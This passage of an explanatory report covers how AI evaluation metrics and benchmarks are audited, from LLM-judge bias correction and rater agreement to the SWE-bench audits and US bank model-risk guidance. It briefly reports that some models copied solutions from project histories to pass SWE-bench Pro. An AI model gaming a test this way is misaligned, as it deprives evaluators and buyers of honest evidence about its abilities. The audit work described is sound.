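The 3.5-point margin treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger pool. If only those 500 questions matter, the uncertainty is smaller, and comes mainly from the chance that the model might answer them differently next time. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy".

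With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*, where *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success and *W* is the average variance between runs on the same question. The variance for benchmark accuracy does not include *B*. The margins of error below are for a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, with *B* at 0.10 and *W* at 0.06.

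| | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.1 points | ±0.7 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±3.5 points | ±2.9 points |

Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of 2.8 points on generalized accuracy, because repeating the same questions can't show how the model does on new ones. An evaluator who runs a small benchmark many times and reports the ±0.7 as if it applied to the whole subject overstates the evidence. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

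AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, these regressions often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. The regressions also separate *B* from *W*. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they were more consistent from run to run on individual table problems.

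That consistency matters to anyone deploying a system. Two agents might each succeed 70% of the time, but one always completes the same 70% of tasks, so its owner can route the rest to a person. The other has a 70% chance on every attempt at any task, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws this contrast using more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft had presented the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

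Checking a metric's reliability can take only a few runs per task, which limits the expense. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to results from many tasks at once. With five runs per task, the model's estimates stayed close to those from 80. The same method can also estimate, with little computation, how much a score depends on the prompt by treating different prompt templates as if they were test items.

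### Changing the wording or the substance

Perturbation tests can reveal that a score depends on something irrelevant, which rerunning an identical test can't do. The auditor changes the input and checks whether the score responds as it should. Some edits should leave the score alone, such as rephrasing an instruction or reordering the fields in a form, while others should change it, such as reversing the conclusion of a correct answer.

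A language model used as a judge to compare two answers may favour whichever comes first, a fault known as position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges can have severe position bias even when their test-retest reliability is above 0.95. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reveal the bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time, but swapping the answers does.

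An auditor needs both edits that change only the wording and edits that change the substance. A judge that passes everything would never react to rewording, so only a change of substance would expose it. It also helps to rerun the judge with no edits to see how much its verdicts vary. If a judge changes 4% of its verdicts on a plain rerun and 5% after rewording, the wording makes little difference. People should check the edits too, since a careless rewording can change the correct answer.

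### Agreement between raters

All of this takes the labels as correct. One way to test them is to have two people label the same items separately, but the share of items on which they agree has the same weakness as accuracy. In the earlier archive, the empty screener would agree with a perfect reviewer 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

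κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The empty screener gets 0 because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 96%.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one class is rare. For example, two reviewers might each catch 90% of relevant documents and correctly reject 95% of irrelevant ones, with independent mistakes.

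| | Half the documents relevant | 4% of the documents relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 86% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both archives and agree more often in the second, yet kappa halves. A rule such as "kappa must exceed 0.6" would approve them for one archive and reject them for the other. The low value is still informative, because more than half of the documents each reviewer flags in the second archive are false alarms. But an auditor can't tell from kappa alone whether the reviewers are careless or relevant documents are rare, and should therefore ask for the counts behind it and for agreement on the relevant documents alone. This agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of documents both reviewers flagged and *b* + *c* is the number only one of them flagged. It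 is 86% in the first archive and 41% in the second.

### Errors in the reference standard

Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong label. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and any system that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors.

The damage can be much greater for other measures. If the reviewers of the 10,000-document archive wrongly marked 1% of its 9,600 irrelevant documents as relevant, the reference standard would list 496 relevant documents, 96 of them by mistake. A perfect screener would flag only the 400 that really are relevant, so its measured sensitivity would be 81%. A rival that had learned the reviewers' habits from their earlier labels could score higher by repeating their mistakes. Wrong labels can also make a system look overconfident. Princeton University researchers saw this in a customer-service benchmark with known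 grading errors, where agents lost marks for being confident in correct answers.

To estimate how accurate the labels are, an auditor has qualified people relabel a sample, which is called re-adjudication. The adjudicators shouldn't see the original label or the system's output, and someone else should settle disagreements between them. The sample should include items where the system and the label agree. Errors are easiest to find where the two disagree, but if only those items are checked, every correction favours the system.

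The working screener from earlier disagreed with the labels on 560 documents. Suppose adjudicators check all 560 and find that the label was wrong in 112. The screener's accuracy rises from 94.4% to 95.5%. The adjudicators then check a random 472 of the 9,440 documents on which screener and label agreed, and find two where both were wrong. Scaled up to all 9,440, that means about 40 more mistakes, which lower the accuracy to 95.1%. Since the estimate of 40 comes from only two documents, the real number could plausibly be from about 5 to 145. If the decision is close, the auditor should check more of the 9,440.

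The choice of adjudicators matters. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking of people who assess search results. "Gold" assessors know the subject and had the original need for information, "silver" assessors know the subject but did not have the need, and "bronze" assessors did not have the need and may not know the subject. When two sources of labels disagree, such as a language model and crowdworkers, either may be wrong, and the only way to tell which is to compare both with a better source.

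### Validating an LLM judge

To validate an LLM judge, the auditor draws outputs from the systems the judge will grade, has qualified people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the labels with the verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, builds on AI 800-2 in its *Best Practice* (2026). This guidance tells evaluators to make the comparison on a representative sample and to keep the judge's logs, and it suggests using several judges or scoring guides. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on different data from the set they report.

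The sample has to contain enough failures to estimate how well the judge catches mistakes. If a system is right 95% of the time, 200 randomly chosen outputs will include only about ten wrong answers.

Some LLM judges do very well. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three on whether two records describe the same thing. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90. Against the humans' combined scores, GPT-4o mini reached 0.74, GPT-4o 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.87. RAND, an American research institute, found that a judge with a single scoring guide sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, and that more elaborate grading methods did worse.

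In 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert gets easier with every expert added, so it is almost no evidence that the judge is accurate.

A vendor's claim that its judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless the vendor says which humans, because the choice of raters can completely change the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which shows they were not answering at random,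 and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups seem to have valued different things.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores and still be biased. A judge that marks every answer one point too low will have a perfect correlation with human scores, but will still fail good systems if there is a pass mark. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset, which is the average gap between machine and human scores. Scores can also depend on the choice of judge. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rescored records of AI research agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median change was 0.04 with the same judge and 0.08 with a different one.

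### Correcting the judge's pass rate

If the auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove the bias from its pass rate. Let *θ* be the share of answers that are really correct. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of wrong answers it fails. The observed pass rate *p* consists of correct answers that the judge passed and wrong answers that it passed by mistake:

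*p* = *θ* × *Se* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = *θ*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and therefore

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 and passes 62% of answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct. The judge passes 540 of these and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 620.

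The correction is small here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If 20% of answers were correct, the same judge's score would be 34%, and if 95% were correct, it would be 86.5%. The judge overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones, so a real gap of 10 points between two systems shrinks to 7.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the judge's error rates. If the judge in the worked example graded 500 answers, and people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure its errors, the corrected pass rate would be 60%, give or take about 9 points. The margin for the raw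 pass rate would be 4 points. Grading unlimited answers would only reduce the corrected rate's margin to about 7 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels.

Lee and colleagues give a case in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate from their numbers is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero.

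### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's *J* and measures how much better the judge is than guessing. A judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a *J* of zero, so the formula has no solution. When *J* is just above zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. Sometimes the corrected rate comes out below 0% or above 100%, which should make the auditor doubt the error rates or the sample size.

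The formula is also little help when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that looked for failures in conversations between customers and AI agents that handle transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one batch it reported no failures at all. Scaling up zero still gives zero, even if the batch contained failures the judge could not recognise. People would have to read the conversations to find out whether it did.

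The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, but system B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. The observed pass rates are 62% for A and 70% for B. An auditor who measured the judge's error rates only on A and used them to correct both pass rates would get 60% and 71%. The correction would widen the gap from 8 points to 11, even though the systems are equally accurate.

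*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. The judge Mistral Large graded answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, the judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing. A second judge had a similar gap. Applying one model's error rates to both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. On mathematics, the second judge had almost the same *J* for both models (0.64 and 0.67), and sharing the error rates was much safer.

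Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the full test, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler points out that this result may tempt people to take the shortcut of measuring a judge's errors once and reusing them for other systems. The biology results show that the mistakes can also depend on who wrote the answer, and checking this requires human labels for each system.

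A different method may make better use of those labels. It starts with the pass rate that people gave a sample of one system's outputs, then adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's pass rates on that sample and on all the outputs. In Fiedler's simulations, a version called PPI++ performed better than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the judge was weak. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the full test, so the sample has to come from the outputs being scored.

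Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, along with the difference between the values and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, each system should have its own error rates. If it includes zero, the evidence for shared error rates is weaker than it looks, because with few labels the interval may also include large differences.

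## What have audits of AI benchmarks found?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many AI benchmarks are public, so outsiders can check whether the questions make sense, the answers are right and the scoring works. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 and found faults even in benchmarks that experts had already reviewed.

### What benchmark papers report

The broadest review is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), not the paper of the same name by Rismani and colleagues. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a language model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. The 29 expert reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it wanted to measure, where its tasks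 came from, how it scored answers, and what its authors concluded.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that quality (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

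These percentages are rough. Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52, calculated as if every answer were equally likely by chance. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time. Still, the coding would have to be very bad to overturn the finding that most of the papers did not use statistics.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

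1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that. If answers need a strict format, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so it can't show how a model copes with larger ones.
4. When reusing old data, state its limitations and compare results with the original.
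5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. Test for it and keep some tasks secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the models' errors to see whether they come from lacking the ability in question.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

A benchmark could follow all eight and still contain a question with the wrong answer. To find those, someone has to open the tasks.

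### Sending an AI agent to read the tasks

A modern benchmark task may include an instruction, a software environment, a reference solution and several test programs, so checking thousands by hand is impractical. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses AI agents to check them. An "evidence collector" first downloads the benchmark, identifies what counts as a task, and writes a script that puts every task into the same format, with its instruction, reference answer, test location and notes on scoring. An "auditor" then opens each task's files and compares the instruction with the tests' requirements. For each problem, it records a category, a severity, the files containing the evidence, an explanation and a suggested fix. The auditor was Claude Opus 4.7, and the average cost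 was about $0.60 per task.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It misleads, or leaves out something needed to pass. | A task asks for an emulator that accepts keyboard input from other programs. The tests accept only a connection at one file path, which the instruction never gives. |
| Environment | The software provided makes the task impossible as described. | The instruction says to inspect a project's history with git, but git isn't installed. |
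| Evaluation | The tests reject good answers or accept bad ones, or the reference answer is wrong. | A question asks what sort of building a work of art was made for. It is a Fra Angelico fresco from a convent in Florence, and the "correct" answer is a royal palace. |

To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving the instruction alone to five experienced developers and asks whether most would produce something the tests accept. If so, the rating is 0, even if the task is hard. A rating of 1 (minor) means a competent person could work out what is missing with some investigation. A rating of 2 (major) means even an expert could not make up for what is missing or wrong.

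Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the auditor found major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major issues, at 13.2%. The rate was 14.1% for coding, 38.4% for professional work, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. Mathematics questions usually have a single numerical answer, while safety tasks often need a complicated grader. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned evaluation.

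The share of tasks with major issues varied widely between benchmarks. Among the safety benchmarks, the auditor found major issues in 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval and 176 of 200 from SeCodePLT. GPQA-Diamond, the small science benchmark discussed earlier, had 5 in 198. The auditor usually took 200 tasks from a large benchmark regardless of how widely it was used, so the 25.7% figure describes this particular collection, not the share of broken tasks in the benchmarks used for a typical model launch.

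### How often the auditor is wrong

The best check on the auditor compared its findings with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made to 22 tasks without seeing those findings. Excluding housekeeping, the fixes addressed 21 separate issues. The auditor had found 14 of them, a strict recall of 66.7%, or 17 if partial matches count. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched a fix, a strict precision of 58.3%. This precision is a lower bound because a finding about a real fault that the maintainers hadn't fixed counts as a mistake. Reviewers fully agreed with eight of the 11 findings they examined on other tasks in the benchmark.

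False flags raise the headline figure of 25.7%, while missed faults lower it. If only 58.3% of the flagged tasks have a major issue, correct flags account for 15.0% of all tasks. If the auditor also misses a third of the faulty tasks, the true share is 15.0/0.667, or about 22%. Wang and colleagues also checked 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks by hand and fully confirmed 73%. Using that precision instead gives 28%. The 25.7% figure may therefore be about right even though many of the individual flags are wrong, so a flag alone is not enough reason to delete a task.

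The calculation is crude. It treats error rates for findings as error rates for tasks, and with only 21 issues the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83%. The recall was also measured in an easier setting, because on Terminal-Bench 2 the auditor could read logs of agents attempting the tasks, whereas for the headline figure it saw only the task files. The 42.2% for safety is even less reliable, because none of the 12 benchmarks checked by hand was a safety benchmark.

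Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested a similar tool, BenchGuard, which has a language model cross-check a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment in a single prompt. They ran it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 issues. The best single model exactly matched 13 of them (54.2%), and five models together matched 20 (83.3%), all for under $15. The five models also produced 272 findings that matched no expert correction. Of these, 24 looked like strong candidates for real problems, covering five distinct issues. Sorting through the findings took less than an hour, so the tool seems worthwhile if a person is available to review its output.

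Using the same model, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the same 24 issues and BenchGuard matched 13. The difference is too small to show which tool is better.

BenchGuard also found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review it. One instruction asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, while the test checked for their ordinary names. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task know their own solution too well to notice what they left out. In BIXBench, one reference program dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts' corrections did not cover it.

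### Errors that pass every check

Comparing the parts of a task doesn't reveal a mistake that the reference answer and the check on it share, because the two agree. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, looked for such mistakes in nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules, such as tax law. They traced the reference answers back to the rules.

OpenExempt, a bankruptcy benchmark, includes a program that calculates how much of each asset a debtor can protect from creditors. The program applies each exemption only once, even where the benchmark's notes allow more than one use. For one car worth $8,200, it gives a maximum of $4,450, but the final reference answer protects all $8,200. Rerunning the program gives $4,450 again, so an auditor who took a successful rerun as proof would have approved it. In DeonticBench, a tax program counts a woman's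 dependent father twice and leaves out the woman herself. The two errors cancel out, so the exemptions total the correct $4,000 and the program passes.

Mistakes like this can spread because OpenExempt gives its calculated amounts to models as solved steps in later tasks. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of these tasks and tested models on them with the original amounts, with corrected amounts, and with none. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with the corrected ones, and all 69 with none. Two other models' scores changed much less.

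Other errors were in the scoring. For a set of tax questions in LegalBench, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this and a second bug raised three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with no change to their answers. In RuleArena's tax tasks, the reference program did not apply an instruction to enter zero instead of a negative number. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 reference answers and cut one model's lead over another from 14 cases to 4.

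Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks deliberately and often examined only selected cases, so their work can't establish how common such errors are. But they found that a single line of code can affect a score more than the differences between models do.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives models real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks them to fix the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and published 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. This version became a standard measure of coding ability, but then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown.

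OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a separate team rechecked any problems they found. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details such as a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

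The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where faults are likely to be concentrated. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and it is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even this minimum makes the top scores hard to interpret. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the 82 flawed ones could account for most of those. Auto Benchmark Audit, using only the task files, had found major issues in just 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in 36. The definitions differ, but it probably missed many flaws.

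The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a later release of the software that contained the answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The questioning showed that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

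In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. That suspicion is fair whenever a company audits a benchmark it competes on, but others can check the evidence task by task. Auto Benchmark Audit independently found major issues in both tasks that OpenAI used to illustrate faulty tests.

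The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, was no better. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

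Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in 12% of the same 731 tasks, and major or minor issues in 31%. Anyone quoting a share of "broken" tasks should therefore say how serious an issue must be to count.

### Repair, retirement and the cleaned-up score

Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers repaired their benchmark, while OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Both decisions make sense because the benchmarks had different faults. Anyone can correct a wrong answer or a bad test once they know about it, but that doesn't help when a model has memorised the solution.

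Xiao and Cai point out that if a repair changes only the reference answer or the scoring, evaluators can rescore saved responses. If it adds missing information to the instruction, they have to rerun the models because the question has changed. If the rules don't determine the right answer, the auditor should mark the task as unresolved instead of inventing an answer.

Retiring a benchmark ends a series of scores that people were using to track progress, and its replacement may have the same faults, as SWE-bench Pro shows. SWE-bench Pro and the benchmark it replaced both drew on project histories, where programmers had written tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would cost more but seems more promising than another round of filtering.

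Deleting the flagged tasks and recalculating the scores takes less work. Wang and colleagues removed every task in which an auditor with access to the agents' logs had found a major or minor issue. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but one lower down climbed eight places and another fell eight. Those systems had started within three points of their neighbours, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. On Terminal-Bench 2, the leader stayed first and the runner-up dropped to fifth.

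Some of that rise is justified, since failing an impossible task is not evidence about a model's ability. But as with relabelling, deleting tasks can bias scores upwards if auditors check only the failures, because they miss the passes that came from lenient tests. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. Auditors examine the 100 failures, find unfair tests in 40 and delete those tasks, which raises the score to 400/460, or 87%. Suppose instead that they repair the tests and examine the passes too. If 30 of the 40 failures become passes, but 40 of the original passes turn out to be incomplete solutions, the score is 390/500, or 78%.

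Lenient tests are common enough to matter. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Xiao and Cai got full marks on a budgeting task from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, with replies that stated the right totals but the opposite of the right decision. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, ignored any question for which a model had submitted no valid answer. Counting those questions as failures lowered the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 58.0% to 47.2%. Tu and colleagues note that corrected scores on ScienceAgentBench moved in both directions. If correcting a benchmark only raises scores, an auditor should ask whether anyone examined the answers that passed.

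Wrong flags are another source of bias. If an auditor tends to mistake hard tasks for unfair ones, deleting those tasks makes the test easier. Wang and colleagues considered this because their auditor could see which tasks the agents had failed. They found that it also flagged tasks the agents had passed, so it wasn't flagging only failures, but it may still have been somewhat too ready to flag them. A stronger test would recalculate the scores using only flags from an auditor that had never seen the results.

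Wang and colleagues also worry that people could inflate a score by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude, so they published all their findings with the evidence and did not release a cleaned leaderboard of their own. Xiao and Cai require anyone who excludes tasks to report how many there were before and after. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing both scores takes little effort, but it protects buyers only if someone sets the rule for excluding tasks before seeing which models it helps.

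## How do banks and their supervisors check the measures used on financial models?

US banks have long had to answer to supervisors about their models, whereas no rule required anyone to audit SWE-bench or GPQA. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

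Bankers use "model" for any quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as a borrower's chance of default. Banks use some metrics to evaluate a model, such as AUC, which measures how well a credit score ranks borrowers. Other metrics are a model's output. Value-at-risk, for example, estimates how much a trading desk could lose, and banks use it to set limits on their traders.

### The 2011 guidance

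The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the text. The guidance attributes model risk to errors in a model or misuse of a sound one. The care programme's algorithm was an example of misuse, since it predicted cost well but the hospital used it to identify need.

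Model validation under SR 11-7 has three parts, the first of which is a review of conceptual soundness. Validators review the design, the evidence for the chosen method and variables, and whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. Developers have to identify, justify and document any proxies in their data, so validators at least know which proxies to check.

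The second part is ongoing monitoring, which checks that the model still works as intended as products, customers and markets change. It includes benchmarking, which here means comparing the model with another model or data source. A mismatch doesn't prove the model wrong, because the other model may be the wrong one, and a close match can give false comfort. Banks should also track overrides, cases where staff ignore or change the model's output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

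Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The right comparison depends on what the model is for. Suppose a model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, and then a recession doubles everyone's risk. The model still ranks the borrowers about as well as before, so its AUC hardly changes. A bank that only wants to pick the safest applicants may not notice a problem, but a bank that set aside money for 200 defaults will have about 400.

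Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to develop the model. Under SR 11-7, good results on held-out data are not a substitute. Held-out data often come from the same years as the training data, so they can't show how the model performs in a different economy. For forecasts that take years to come true, such as mortgage defaults, banks should add early-warning measures and still back-test once the outcomes are known.

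All three parts depend on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to have them fixed. SR 11-7 suggests checking their influence by looking for actual cases in which validation changed a model or its use. Complaints from the model's users can't replace this analysis, because people rarely challenge a result that favours them.

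Internal audit examines whether validation is rigorous but does not repeat it. Auditors check that the bank's list of models is complete, that validations happened on time, and that validators have the incentives and standing to report bad news. Audit staff who have done validation work should not assess the overall framework, because they would be judging their own work.

### What changed in April 2026

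On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2, whose text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation, and the separate role for internal audit, but expects less of banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | All banks should confirm that their practices conform | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
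| Size of bank | The FDIC's version generally leaves out banks with under $1 billion in assets | Most relevant to banks with over $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | People independent enough to be objective, with the rigour of the review mattering more than the organisation chart |
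| Tests during development | No substitute for back-testing | One form of outcomes analysis |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

There is a reasonable case for much of this. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from validating them every year, and the money could go to riskier models. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But the treatment of development tests is a loss for anyone auditing a metric, because a bank can now describe the developer's own tests as outcomes analysis, although validators are still supposed to review them.

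SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, but it covers other machine-learning models. It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to a language model that summarises loan applications. The agencies left banks to decide on controls for the excluded systems through their own risk management.

In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI. The law firm Goodwin noted the promise in May in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), and the consulting firm CRA still described the request as planned on July 9 in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

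By June, regulators were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

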